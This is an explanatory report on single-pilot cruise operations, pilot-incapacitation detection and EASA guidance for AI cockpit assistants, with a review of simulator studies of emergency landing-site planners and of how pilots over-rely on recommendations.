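The 15-minute rule largely failed. Captains broke it in 11 of the 18 runs, by entering data or joining in decisions, and several called it artificial. They had not been asleep, so they had little reason to feel they needed the time. Obeying the rule also caused a problem for one pilot, who kept flying towards Iceland and away from the airports in Britain while he waited for his captain.

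The experiment had no comparison runs with two pilots on duty throughout, so it cannot show how many of these mistakes eMCO caused. Ordinary crews also choose poor airports. The experiment does show that a second pilot caught errors, often through the briefing.

A separate experiment in an A320 simulator studied sleep inertia, fatigue and boredom. Zon and Roelen report that crews handled an engine fire as well after an aborted segment as in normal operations. The resting pilot had been awake for less than three minutes when the fire began, but was already in the cockpit, which made the test easier than if the pilot had been called from a bunk. Crews also said they found it hard to work as a team again.

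More worryingly, pilots in 80 per cent of the A320 crews reported high levels of fatigue during the segment, and several of those flying alone believed they had briefly nodded off. A pilot who needs monitoring may therefore just be bored and tired.

### What sensors can detect

In *Report on pilot incapacitation management*, Roelen, Simons and colleagues (2024) reviewed the ways a machine might detect that a pilot is unfit. They found no single instrument that detects every kind of incapacitation.

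| Method | What it may reveal | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | A stopped heart; stress or fatigue | Talking, movement or a badly fitting wrist strap disturbs the signal |
| Eye tracking | Closed eyes, staring, drowsiness | Sunglasses, changing light and head movements |
| Brain waves (EEG) | Sleep, wandering attention | Needs electrodes on the head; picks up electrical interference |
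| Infrared measurement of blood oxygen in the brain | Changes in brain activity | Slow to respond and long to calibrate |
| Monitoring of the pilot's inputs | Long inactivity or senseless commands | A healthy pilot may touch very little in the cruise |

Boeing already has an input monitor, which displays the message "PILOT RESPONSE" when nobody has used certain switches for a set time. Airbus worked on a similar device in the early 2000s, but a study of 28 pilots found that inputs alone did not reliably reveal fatigue. Railways use a dead man's switch, which brakes the train if the driver stops operating it. Drivers can learn to operate it almost automatically, and in the 2003 Waterfall accident in Australia its pedal stayed down although the driver was incapacitated.

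Designers of any detector must also balance false alarms against missed or late ones. A sensitive detector will often go off when the pilot is healthy. Roelen and colleagues warn that one that needs strong evidence may not react until the pilot has been asleep or dead for several minutes.

The trade-off is worse because sudden collapse is rare. A detector that gave one false alarm every 1,000 hours would give 1,000 false alarms in a million hours. Over the same period, the American rate of 0.45 cases per million hours implies fewer than one real medical collapse. Each false alarm would wake a sleeping pilot, and crews would soon learn to distrust the detector.

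Subtle or partial incapacitation seems far more common, so a detector would have more cases to find. The 6,300 European pilots surveyed for the study reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. The survey did not define the term, and the answers probably include a good deal of tiredness, since fatigue was the problem pilots mentioned most. Sensors are worst at detecting these subtle cases, whereas a colleague can notice an odd reply and ask another question.

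Zon and Roelen considered sending a cabin crew member into the cockpit every 15 minutes or so. These visits would reveal that the pilot had collapsed, though perhaps 15 minutes late. They might miss subtler signs of incapacitation, particularly if the visitor asked the same questions each time. They are also impossible on a cargo flight with no cabin crew.

Privacy is another obstacle. European data protection law and medical confidentiality may prevent airlines from monitoring pilots' vital signs at all, and Zon and Roelen expect pilots to reject any invasive monitoring.

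### From collapse to handover

A pilot flying alone at 35,000 feet could have a seizure while the other pilot is asleep. None of the A350 crews in the study faced this, but the study has enough figures to estimate the sequence of events.

| Time after the collapse | Event | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 min | Pilot collapses; autopilot continues | Starting assumption |
| 1.5 min | Monitoring system raises the alarm | Average time for a human colleague to detect subtle incapacitation in a 1971 study; the range was 30 seconds to 4 minutes |
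| 4.5 min | Resting pilot reaches the seat | Three minutes in the A350 simulator, with pilots who were already awake |
| 16.5 min | Resting pilot may act and decide | 15-minute rule in the A350 simulator |
| 36.5 min | Sleep inertia has worn off | Up to 35 minutes after waking, according to earlier research |

The first figure is a target, since no existing system has been shown to match a human colleague. If the alarm depended on a cabin crew visit every 15 minutes, the last stage could come 50 minutes after the pilot's collapse.

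In the meantime the aircraft must fly safely without a pilot's help. The autopilot must stay engaged through failures that would disconnect many of today's autopilots, and something must stop the unconscious pilot from interfering with the controls, as the Lufthansa co-pilot's foot nearly did in 2024. Roelen and colleagues would also require the aircraft to avoid other traffic, make an emergency descent and deal with an engine fire automatically. Airbus already offers automatic traffic avoidance and emergency descent. On routes over the Himalayas the aircraft would also need automatic ground collision avoidance, unless airlines chose not to use eMCO there.

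A sudden loss of cabin pressure would leave the least time to react. Above 35,000 feet, a person has about 15 seconds of useful consciousness. The resting pilot would have to wake, understand the alarm and put on a mask within that time, or sleep with the mask on.

A conscious colleague would brief the returning pilot on the state of the aircraft and the flight, what had happened during the rest, and what the colleague had done about it. The two would then agree who does what. If the colleague has collapsed, the aircraft has to supply as much of this as it can. Roelen and colleagues suggest that the wake-up alarm should include a distinct sound or a spoken message giving the reason, but they doubt how much a person who has just woken will absorb.

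On reaching the cockpit, the pilot's first task is to establish whether the aircraft is in a safe state. If it is, the next is to move the incapacitated pilot clear of the controls and begin first aid, probably with help from the cabin crew. They may not know that the pilot giving orders was asleep five minutes ago, and it can become unclear who is in charge. Only then comes the rest of the picture:

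- the aircraft's speed, height, systems and fuel, and the situation in the cabin
- anything that changed during the rest
- position, the weather ahead, and the latest instructions from air traffic control
- whether the flight needs to land soon, and where

Niedermeier and Buch recommend that the crew discuss possible diversion airports and their weather before the rest begins. Zon and Roelen favour text messages between controllers and pilots because a returning pilot can read earlier messages, whereas a radio call that nobody heard is lost.

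Partial incapacitation poses a different problem because the other pilot may not notice it. If a system failure sets off a panic attack in the pilot on duty, the aircraft may wake the resting pilot because of the failure. The returning pilot then finds a colleague who is upright and awake but has stopped functioning. A briefing from that colleague could be worse than none, so the returning pilot needs an independent record to check it against.

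The only conscious pilot would be expected to act before 15 or 35 minutes had passed, but Zon and Roelen say researchers do not yet know enough to determine which decisions a groggy pilot can safely make. People judge their own sleep inertia poorly. Washing the face and exposure to noise may shorten it, but the evidence for flight crews is limited.

### The finding of 2025

Zon and Roelen concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". Their main reasons were that machines detect incapacitation later and less accurately than a colleague does, that nothing replaces the second pilot's cross-checks, and that a pilot may be impaired for half an hour after waking.

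The study found that the safety of eMCO had not been proven. It did not measure an accident rate or show that eMCO must be more dangerous. The manufacturers said that eMCO aircraft would monitor the pilot, but gave no details of how these systems worked or how well. Nor did the manufacturers describe the systems meant to support the handover, so the researchers could not judge them. The A350 experiment had only nine crews and no real sleep, and the 90-second standard for detection comes from a single study more than 50 years old. A manufacturer with good data could challenge much of the assessment if it published the data.

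### The arguments for and against

Manufacturers argue that airliners are already automated enough for one pilot to manage long periods of cruise, provided that new systems, procedures and training fill the gaps. One pilot already manages alone while the other takes controlled rest or visits the lavatory. A pilot who has slept in a proper rest area might also be fresher for the landing, though Zon and Roelen could not say whether crews would be less tired overall. In the simulator, most pilots coped with the medical emergency and all completed the hydraulic checklist, which gives the manufacturers' argument some support.

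Airlines would have to pay for new equipment and training, and Zon and Roelen expected no economic benefit unless regulators also allowed two pilots to work longer duties. Otherwise, airlines would still need the extra pilots on long flights. Zon and Roelen found no sign that such a change was planned.

Pilots in the A350 experiment worried that if the length of a flight depended on completed rest segments, calling a colleague back early could make the destination unreachable within legal working hours. The lone pilot would be under pressure to cope without calling for help. Almost all the participants also missed having someone to check their actions. This mutual monitoring, which ALPA defends, is the core of the unions' case, and eMCO removes it for hours at a time.

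The subject was contentious enough to affect how the study was run. Ferraiuolo (2025) records in *Final report on stakeholder engagement* that Airbus, Dassault and Embraer sat in the consultation group with pilots' associations, and that EASA kept the project away from public conferences and asked it to stop promoting its website.

The first medical objection is that screening misses many causes of incapacitation. Between 50 and 70 per cent of in-flight incapacitations come from problems such as stomach infections and blocked ears, which a periodic examination cannot predict. Roelen and colleagues add that examiners miss at least half of pilots' mental health problems, because pilots hide them.

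The study's upper estimate for sudden and complete incapacitation rises with age, from about 0.06 per million hours for pilots under 45 to about one per million hours for those aged 55 to 64. The higher rate is roughly the limit under the 1% rule. At that rate, a pilot has about a one in 400,000 chance of being suddenly and completely incapacitated during a 150-minute segment.

Having one pilot in the cruise would also make lavatory breaks difficult. The pilot flying would have to stay strapped in for the whole segment, but healthy pilots go a little over two hours on average between visits. A pilot who could not wait would have to leave the controls to a colleague who had just woken up. Sitting still for so long might also raise the risk of blood clots, but nobody has studied that risk in these conditions.

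### The "smart cockpit"

After the study, EASA turned to the "smart cockpit", its term for more advanced cockpit technology. It would first assess how this technology benefits ordinary two-pilot flights, before anyone relied on it to replace one of the pilots. This reverses the order of the original proposal. EASA's May 2026 bulletin on cockpit occupancy also suggests a move away from eMCO.

The A350 pilots suggested a system that proposes diversion airports after checking their weather, their runways and the effect of any failures on the landing distance. Another suggestion was to feed failures automatically into the landing calculation, which the crews had to do by hand. The pilots also missed having a second pilot to check irreversible actions, such as shutting down an engine, before they took them. Niedermeier and Buch propose that the aircraft provide this check. One captain wanted the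 returning pilot's display to include a box summarising the situation.

That summary would already be useful on long flights where extra pilots take over after a rest. European rules do not specify what those pilots must be told. Under the official guidance for controlled rest, there should be an "appropriate briefing", but the crew decides what it covers.

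## European guidance on AI systems that work with a crew

EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published as Issue 2 in March 2024, is the closest thing aviation has to a written requirement that a machine explain its advice to a pilot and take in the pilot's answer, but it is not binding. It covers systems that learn from data, and one of its examples is a virtual co-pilot that would share the work with a single human pilot.

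### What binds a manufacturer

EASA writes that Issue 2 is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance" and that following it does not guarantee approval. EASA may still refer to the document when settling the certification terms of a particular project.

In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment. According to EASA, it proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act, a general law in force since August 2024. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the requirements as independent of any one technology and lists transparency and human oversight among their subjects. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes the notice as the first step of a two-stage proposal.

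The second text is a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August 2026. It adds systems that learn by trial and error, systems that reason from explicit knowledge, and operations with no human present. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post from mefby, reports that the proposal also covers large language models. In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators that September, EASA (2026) still described both texts as proposals.

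Manufacturers have to meet the ordinary certification requirements. For large aeroplanes, CS 25.1302 requires a cockpit design that helps prevent crew errors and lets the crew manage those that occur. EASA considers this specification a valid starting point for the simplest AI systems. But regulators wrote it for conventional automation, and it does not require a machine to weigh a pilot's argument.

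EASA will not initially accept components trained on labelled examples for functions that need software assurance level A, the highest, or level B. These components must also have stopped learning before approval. A virtual co-pilot that had to save the aircraft after the human pilot collapsed would probably need level A or B, so EASA would not yet approve this kind of system in that role, although it has written objectives for it.

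### Who has authority at each level

EASA classifies AI systems by what they do and how much authority the pilot keeps. It defines authority as the ability of the pilot or the system to make decisions without the other's approval.

| Level | What the machine does | Pilot's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Gathers or analyses information | Full | Points out nearby aircraft |
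| 1B, assistance | Helps the pilot choose between options | Full | Suggests a diversion airport |
| 2A, cooperation | Carries out actions under the pilot's direction | Full | Sets up the aircraft for landing |
| 2B, collaboration | Makes some decisions itself and acts on them | Partial | Virtual co-pilot |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts; a person can step in after an alert | Limited | Drone fleet with one supervisor |
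| 3B, non-supervised automation | Decides and acts with nobody involved | None | Fully autonomous flight |

"Partial" authority at Level 2B means that the machine may make some decisions without the pilot's prior approval. The pilot must still be able to intervene in every action it takes, and remains accountable for the flight. The pilot therefore keeps final authority up to and including Level 2B, so a learning system that locked out a hostile pilot could not qualify as Level 2.

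At Level 2A, the designers divide the tasks between the pilot and the machine in advance. At Level 2B, the pilot and the machine can redistribute tasks during the flight, within limits the designers set. In one of EASA's examples, the machine manages speed during a descent while the pilot manages attitude and trim and leaves the throttles alone. That split needs care because thrust also affects attitude, as the 1994 incident at Orly showed.

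A system's level reflects its most advanced capability and does not change in flight. An ordinary autopilot has no level, because the scheme applies only to systems that contain machine learning.

### What an explanation should contain

From Level 1B upwards, EASA expects designers to identify which of the system's outputs need explaining (objective EXP-10). Each explanation must be clear (EXP-11) and must help the pilot judge whether the advice is sound (EXP-12). It might include the system's goal, the facts it used, the weight it gave each one and any trade-off between cost and risk. It might also name the sources, since two pilots can disagree about the weather just because they are reading different reports.

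The right amount of detail in an explanation depends on the task, the urgency, and the pilot's expertise and trust in the system (EXP-13). A long one takes up attention in an emergency, while a short one may leave the pilot unsure what the machine is doing. EASA suggests a pilot who trusts the system may accept less detail. But that pilot is also the least likely to question a wrong answer, so it would be safer to base the amount of detail on how much harm a mistake could do. Pilots can ask for more detail (EXP-16), but they will do so only if they already have doubts.

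The timing of an explanation also matters (EXP-15). If the system is about to lower the landing gear, which changes how the aircraft flies, it should tell the crew first, or explain afterwards if there is no time. EASA also counts training as a form of explanation, since a pilot who has learned how the system works can often interpret its behaviour unaided.

Other objectives require the designer to ensure that each explanation is valid (EXP-17) and the system to indicate the level of confidence in its output (EXP-04). The system must also inform the pilot when operating conditions make it unsafe to use (EXP-19).

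Engineers and accident investigators need much more technical detail than pilots do. For them, EXP-09 calls for recording the system's inputs, outputs and exchanges with the crew, including, if necessary, voices and images of what the pilot did. Investigators of Aeroflot 593 had the crew's voices but no images, so they had to infer from small movements of an aileron that the co-pilot was holding his wheel.

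### Sharing a picture and disagreeing about it

Under the first teamwork objectives, the machine needs its own representation of the aircraft, the surroundings and the pilot's condition (HF-01). It should use this to improve the pilot's awareness (HF-02) and to support an understanding of the situation that both share (HF-03).

To meet HF-03, EASA suggests that the shared picture should reflect the pilot's, and that the machine should be able to change its own version when the pilot asks. This makes sense if the pilot has seen something the sensors missed, but it is dangerous if the pilot is mistaken. On Aeroflot 593, the pilots attributed the unexplained turn to a holding area. A machine that accepted their explanation would have lost the one fact they needed, that nothing in the programmed route called for a turn. A safer design would record the pilot's belief separately from the measurements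 and point out any conflict.

Several other objectives do require the machine to disagree. In complex but normal operations, it should recognise a poor strategy, propose a better one with reasons, and act accordingly if the pilot rejects it (HF-05). When something has gone wrong, it should share its diagnosis and a plan, and process the pilot's arguments (HF-06). When time is short, it should detect poor decisions and alert the pilot (HF-07). It should also be able to propose alternatives and support its position (HF-08).

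For HF-07, EASA suggests looking for signs such as stress in the pilot's voice, but a pilot who is short of oxygen may sound calm.

If designers choose natural speech, further objectives require the machine to acknowledge what the pilot intends (HF-10) and to detect and resolve misunderstandings (HF-11 to HF-13). Designers can instead choose a fixed vocabulary, like the one pilots use on the radio. EASA expects fewer errors with fixed phrases, but the pilot has to remember them, possibly under stress.

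### An engine failure and three airports

Suppose a twin-engined airliner loses its right engine in the cruise. One pilot is at the controls with a Level 2B assistant, and three airports are within reach.

| Airport | Flying time | Runway | Landing distance needed | Other information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 min | 2,000 m, wet | 1,900 m | Weather report is 50 minutes old |
| B | 35 min | 3,000 m, dry | 1,600 m | Recent report of good weather |
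| C | 70 min | 3,500 m, dry | 1,600 m | Airline's maintenance base |

The pilot has to control the aircraft first. The assistant should not talk over the pilot's call to air traffic control unless it has something more urgent to report (HF-14). The pilot could also tell it to handle the radio for the rest of the flight, which EASA gives as an example of changing the division of tasks (HF-09).

Next, under HF-06, the assistant should identify the failed engine, give the cause, propose a plan and explain the consequences, such as a lower cruising altitude. The sensors may detect a drop in oil pressure but not its cause, so the assistant should make clear which part of its diagnosis is a guess. EASA's suggestions for meeting HF-06 are of limited help here because they deal mostly with faults in the AI system and the services it depends on, such as a dead radio transmitter.

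The assistant recommends airport B. It explains that B leaves 1,400 metres of spare runway, compared with 100 metres at A, but takes 15 minutes longer to reach. Airport C would mean a further 35 minutes on one engine, mainly for the airline's convenience. To satisfy EXP-12, the assistant should make clear that it gave runway length priority over flight time. It should also give the age of A's weather report, so that a pilot with a newer one can correct it.

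The pilot agrees and asks for "the second one", meaning B, the second-nearest airport on the map. But the assistant's list puts B first and A second, so the assistant selects A. If it replied only "OK", the pilot might not notice. HF-10 calls for the assistant to acknowledge the pilot's intention, and EASA adds that the pilot should be able to detect a misinterpretation easily. The assistant should therefore read back "airport A" and show the new route before flying it.

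If the pilot repeats the request or reverses the change, the assistant should treat that as a sign of misinterpretation (HF-12). It could then ask which of the two airports the pilot meant and highlight both on the map (HF-13). The pilot must be able to switch off speech and use the screen instead (HF-21).

The cabin crew now report smoke, which none of the assistant's sensors has detected, and the pilot wants to go to A after all. HF-06 requires the assistant to "process and act upon" the pilot's arguments. Processing them should mean comparing the airports again, not just changing the route. With smoke on board, landing 15 minutes earlier may matter more than an extra 1,300 metres of runway. The assistant should switch its recommendation to A and warn that there is little room for a long touchdown. If its designers never prepared it for smoke, it should tell the pilot that its ranking of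 the airports is no longer reliable.

If there is no smoke and the pilot chooses C without giving a reason, the assistant should warn the pilot and propose B again. If the pilot refuses, the assistant has to help with the flight to C. EASA does not specify how often it should repeat its objection. Objecting again if the remaining engine began to overheat would be useful, but objecting every minute would encourage the pilot to switch the assistant off.

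The pilot might also be choosing C because of confusion or illness. A human co-pilot could take control after two failed challenges, but a Level 2 machine could not keep control against the pilot's will, because the pilot must be able to intervene in everything it does.

### Tool or team member

EASA writes that AI systems "will soon become teammates". The American regulator, the FAA, avoids such language, and its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* advises the industry to treat AI as a tool and not to personify it. Calling a machine a colleague can blur the difference between people, who hold licences and answer for their decisions, and equipment, which has to meet design requirements. The FAA's 2025 framework for aircraft automation describes even the word "assistant" as misleading.

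EASA shares part of this concern. To avoid personification, it calls the machine's picture of events "situation representation", although it keeps "shared situation awareness" for ease of reading. Under HF-15, a system that uses natural speech must also provide information about its capabilities and limits, because human-like conversation can make users too confident in it, an argument very close to the FAA's.

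Studying the pilot and the machine as a team is still worthwhile. They can work from different pictures of the situation, pursue different goals or each leave a task to the other. Human crews have routines for preventing these problems, and designers who think about teamwork are more likely to provide equivalents. For example, HF-04 adapts the cross-check between two people by requiring the machine to request the pilot's validation of a decision when procedures call for it.

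Designers could include a cross-check or a read-back without calling the machine a teammate, so the dispute makes little difference to much of the engineering. It matters more when regulators decide how many pilots an aircraft needs, because a manufacturer could present a "team member" as a substitute for a pilot, although nothing in EASA's objectives establishes that it can replace one. The FAA's advice guards against this. The FAA's framework also classifies each task separately, according to whether the pilot has to watch it. EASA's single level helps determine which objectives apply to the whole system, but a pilot would need the separate description of who does what to know which tasks to watch.

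### Testing the objectives

Most of the objectives require an ability, such as recognising a poor strategy, but set no pass mark. EASA concedes that current technology may not meet some of them. Its suggestions for showing compliance mostly describe further design features, so a manufacturer would have to propose many of the measurements.

Researchers could test EXP-12 in a simulator by giving pilots both good and bad recommendations, with and without explanations. Useful explanations would lead pilots to accept more of the good recommendations and reject more of the bad ones. Explanations that led pilots to accept more of both would be persuasive but unsafe.

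For EXP-17, testers could change whichever fact the explanation presents as decisive. In the example, runway length counted against airport A. If testers gave A a dry 3,000-metre runway and the assistant still recommended B, its explanation would have been false or incomplete. To test how the assistant responds to arguments, they could have pilots give it true, false and irrelevant reasons for changing airport. Only reasons that are both true and relevant should change its recommendation.

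Tests of speech recognition need to include cockpit noise and stressed voices, since EASA expects both to make recognition worse. The most important measure would be how often the machine did the wrong thing even after reading back the request. Testers would also have to count unnecessary questions, because a machine that queried every instruction would make few mistakes but be very tiring to use.

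Rare errors require many trials. If a system makes no errors in n independent trials, the highest error rate still consistent with that result, at 95 per cent confidence, is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system makes no errors in 18 trials, the number of runs in the European A350 experiment, its true error rate could still be as high as about 15 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 trials with no errors. A manufacturer can play thousands of recorded requests to a speech system, but it needs real pilots to measure how they respond to the system's explanations. Some of those pilots should be tired when tested, because EASA tells regulators to ask whether the human's role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations.

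## Experiments with assistants that lay out options

In 2010, NASA gave airline crews in a simulator a program that ranked emergency landing sites. The program generally led to quicker decisions in bad weather, but several crews chose a long runway that it had ranked low, and almost all of them crashed. In a later experiment, pilots made the opposite mistake and accepted a recommendation that left out an important fact.

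### How NASA's planner scores a runway

NASA built its Emergency Landing Planner for damaged airliners. Adaptive control software first compensates for the damage to steady the aircraft, and the planner then ranks the runways within range. In *An Emergency Landing Planner for Damaged Aircraft*, Meuleau, Plaunt and colleagues define risk as the expected number of deaths, including deaths on the ground, and estimate it from the route, the approach, the runway and the airport's emergency services.

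For each straight leg of the route, the chance of keeping control is:

P = (s × 0.9^w × 0.99)^D

D is the length of the leg in nautical miles, and s is the chance that the damaged aircraft stays under control for one mile in calm air. The severity of the weather, w, is 0 (none) or runs from 1 (light) to 5 (extreme). The 0.99 allows for the damage getting worse. Each turn lowers the chance further.

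Low cloud and poor visibility on the approach lower a runway's score. Visibility below half a mile scores zero, and visibility of three miles or more carries no penalty. The score rises linearly between those limits, so one mile scores 0.2.

The runway length needed, in feet, is roughly:

length = 40 × (approach speed − headwind)

Suppose a damaged aircraft has to approach at 190 knots. It needs 7,600 feet of runway with no wind but only 6,400 feet with a 30-knot headwind, so the headwind makes a 7,000-foot runway long enough. Water, snow or ice on the runway can double the length needed. The planner also rates a runway lower for crosswind and for a lack of fire and medical services.

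These figures are too crude to be real probabilities. The 0.99 factor alone would give a damaged aircraft only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a 100-mile flight. The designers wanted only to rank the options sensibly, and decided not to show pilots the numbers.

Pilots saw up to five options on each page of a small cockpit screen. Each entry showed the airport, runway, length, distance and direction, with two-letter codes for the main risks, such as RL for runway length and CE for a low cloud ceiling. Selecting an option drew its route on the map as a dashed line, and pressing another key made it the active route. The planner took under six seconds to produce the list and could keep updating it.

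### Five crews in the simulator

*The Emergency Landing Planner Experiment* (Meuleau, Neukom and colleagues) tested five crews of current or recently retired airline pilots for two days each. Each crew flew 16 emergencies, with damage to the fin, the tailplane or the left wing, in mild or severe weather. They had one of three aids: a plain list of nearby airports grouped by runway length, a list ranked by risk, or the full planner, which also accounted for weather along the way and drew a route.

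In mild weather the planner made no measurable difference, because a large airport nearby was usually the best choice and crews found it easily. In severe weather, crews had to check one airport after another. In a few particularly difficult cases, crews with the plain list took more than 20 minutes to decide, while crews with the planner took four or five.

Such delays can remove options. In one run with a damaged left wing, the best route at the moment of damage began with a right turn. By the time the crew had decided, that turn was no longer practical, because the aircraft was hard to bank to the right.

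Several crews were tempted by a 13,000-foot runway at Colorado Springs, where visibility was one mile in blowing snow and there was a strong crosswind. The top-ranked alternative had a 7,000-foot runway, good visibility and a strong headwind. Crews who chose the shorter runway generally landed safely, while those who chose Colorado Springs almost always lost control. Meuleau and colleagues do not say how many of the crews who chose Colorado Springs could see the ranking. For any who could, its low rank and a couple of two-letter codes did not outweigh the appeal of a long runway.

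The pilots were sometimes right to differ from the planner. They preferred gentler turns and a longer final approach when the aircraft was hard to control, and they considered how rough the ground was near the runway, which the planner did not include. The researchers concluded from these disagreements that they should change the planner's route-finding and risk model.

The crews liked the planner even in mild weather, because it gave them a route clear of terrain and reduced their work. But five crews are too few for firm statistics, and Meuleau and colleagues call many of their results anecdotal. The pilots also came to know the airports and the damage during the trial, and seemed tired by the second afternoon. The adaptive controller gave them time to think, which a crew struggling to hold a damaged aircraft level would not have had.

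### Letting the pilot adjust the ranking

A fixed ranking of landing sites may not suit every emergency. With a fire on board, a crew might accept a short runway nearby that they would reject after a minor fault. In *Development and Evaluation of an Automated Path Planning Aid*, Watts, Christmann and colleagues (2012) tested a dial that let the pilot tell the machine how serious the situation was. Turning it changed which types of landing site appeared in the list.

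Eight airline pilots each sat in the co-pilot's seat of a mock cockpit while a recording of the captain described an emergency. The captain was supposedly flying, and the pilot had only to choose where to land from between three and six possible sites. Each pilot faced eight emergencies, four with the dial and four without. Half of the emergencies were familiar, such as an engine failure or a fire, and half were failures the pilots had not specifically trained for, such as a stuck elevator.

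With the dial, pilots chose better sites in most of the cases tested. They decided more slowly on average but faster in the unfamiliar emergencies. This suggests that narrowing the list helps most when a pilot has no practised response.

However, the way the researchers measured good choices had a serious weakness. One expert with more than 20,000 flight hours had scored every site in advance. The machine displayed those scores, and the researchers used the same scores to judge the pilots. A pilot who took the top site without reading anything would have done perfectly. The experiment could therefore show whether the dial helped pilots find a good site, but not whether they would notice if the machine ranked a bad site highly.

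In an earlier study by Layton and colleagues, summarised by Watts and colleagues, pilots and air traffic controllers planned routes with three versions of a tool. One only evaluated routes that the user sketched, one could also propose a route within limits the user set, and one proposed a route using its own limits. People explored more possibilities with the two versions that made proposals, but they also tended to favour the proposed route, even when they had set the limits themselves.

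### A recommendation or continuous support

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, compared a finished recommendation with help that begins before anything goes wrong. They recruited 32 professional pilots, 30 of them co-pilots, from four German airlines. Each pilot sat alone at an Airbus A320 simulator with a tablet that showed a map and a table of nearby airports, with their runways, weather, flying time and remaining fuel. Eight pilots used each of four versions.

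The recommendation version appeared only after an emergency began and labelled up to three airports as the best. The continuous version was on throughout the flight and highlighted possible problems, such as a wet runway, in yellow or red. In an emergency, the pilot selected what had happened and the highlights changed accordingly, but this version never recommended an airport. A third version gave continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency. The fourth showed the table without highlights or recommendations once the emergency had begun.

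The most revealing scenario was a flight from Egypt to Hamburg. About an hour before landing, the pilots learned that a power failure had closed Hamburg for at least several hours. The tablet's top recommendation was Hanover, which had good weather and good ground transport to Hamburg. But the system did not account for traffic, and many other flights bound for Hamburg would also divert to Hanover. Zhang and colleagues counted pilots as over-relying on the system if they chose Hanover without considering the extra traffic.

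| Version | Normal flight | Emergency | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Nothing | Up to three recommended airports | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | Highlights | Adjusted highlights | 4 of 8 |
| Both | Highlights | Up to three recommended airports | 3 of 8 |
| Plain table | Nothing | Table only | 1 of 8 |

The researchers had told the pilots that the system considered only what was in the table, and had encouraged them to think beyond it. Six of the eight pilots who were given the recommendation still overlooked traffic. The two who remembered traffic had ignored the recommendation at first and worked out their own options.

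Only the difference between the recommendation and the plain table was statistically significant. The gap between six pilots and three is weak evidence for combining the two kinds of support, because with groups of eight, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in six. When asked, the researchers also said that the airline preferred three airports, including Hanover, so the tablet was not the only influence.

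The result for continuous support shows that a machine can steer a pilot towards an airport without recommending it. The tablet highlighted slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin. Pilots with the plain table saw the same runway reports and dismissed them as unimportant. Many pilots who saw the red highlighting found it hard to ignore, even though they judged the runways safe.

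Another scenario shows why agreement with a machine does not prove over-reliance. A passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the system recommended Casablanca. Four pilots consulted in advance had preferred Faro in Portugal or a return to Tenerife, so the researchers expected resistance. But 31 of the 32 pilots tested chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight with the plain table. Casablanca was about ten minutes closer than Faro, and most pilots would have gone there without advice.

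### How much time the advice saved

After an engine failure on a flight from Geneva to London, pilots with the plain table took the longest to decide. On average, those with the recommendation decided about 85 seconds sooner, those with continuous support 99 seconds sooner, and those with both 119 seconds sooner. The differences among the last three groups could easily be due to chance.

In the heart attack scenario, pilots with both kinds of support decided 82 seconds sooner than those with the recommendation alone, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Many of the pilots with both had already chosen Casablanca for an urgent emergency, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan. Pilots with the recommendation alone had to check it before deciding.

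Continuous support helped less when something interrupted the pilot's thinking. Dealing with the failed engine took several minutes, and by then the aircraft had flown on and some of the earlier preparation was out of date. In the Hamburg scenario, pilots had prepared to land quickly, but they needed an airport convenient for the passengers.

Thirty of the 32 pilots said that the main benefit was having so much information in one place. Seventeen found recommendations helpful or asked for them, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. Pilots most often asked what the figures included, for example whether the fuel shown at an airport allowed for the final reserve. Few asked how the program worked.

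Some pilots suggested showing the recommendation only after the pilot had made a choice. One compared this to a captain who asks for the co-pilot's opinion before giving his own, so that the co-pilot does not simply agree. A few pilots changed the system's criteria to see whether their preferred airport would move up the list. One reconsidered when he could not get his to the top.

### Speech, countdowns and moving throttles

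How an assistant presents information also affects whether the pilot can use it. *Principles for 'intelligent assistant' systems in future flight deck design* (Saunders, Blundell and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which four experienced pilots flew alone in a simulator, as if the other pilot were incapacitated. The assistant worked through the checklist for shutting down an engine with overheated oil rather than ranking options, and could do so whether or not the pilot was in the seat.

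The pilots tried three kinds of cue: a colour-coded checklist with a countdown to each action, a voice that narrated the actions, and throttle levers that moved by themselves. All four pilots tried each kind separately, and two also tried them in combination. The researchers interviewed the pilots after every run.

The pilots disliked continuous narration because it could mask radio calls and warnings. One found the voice calming but expected to miss what it said while concentrating on a radio call. The researchers still concluded from the interviews that narration had helped the pilots follow what the machine was doing. The pilots wanted chimes for routine steps, speech for important events and a way to silence the voice.

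The visual cues also caused trouble. One pilot watched a countdown reach zero and waited for the machine to act, then realised the step was his. Another said he could not fly properly while reading the display to work out what the machine was doing. The machine also left some critical steps to the pilot, who then had to take over a half-finished checklist.

Pilots had helped set the delays before each action, usually five to ten seconds, but found them too short in the simulator. They wanted to arrange a descent with air traffic control first, because the aircraft was too high to hold its altitude on one engine. Several would have preferred a button to start the checklist when they were ready.

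Saunders and colleagues collected opinions and did not measure errors or reaction times. With four pilots, they could not establish which cue works best. But the complaint about masking deserves attention, because a pilot whose colleague is incapacitated has to handle the radio as well as fly.

### A poor brief and a good one

The Hamburg scenario can show how much a pilot needs to hear or read. A poor brief would be:

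*Hamburg closed. Divert to Hanover.*

Spoken at 150 words a minute, this takes two seconds. It gives the pilot no reason to think about traffic, and no alternative to compare. A better brief would be:

*Hamburg is closed for several hours. Hanover has the better weather; Berlin is closer and its slightly wet runway is usable. Not checked: how many other Hamburg flights are heading for Hanover. Ask air traffic control before choosing.*

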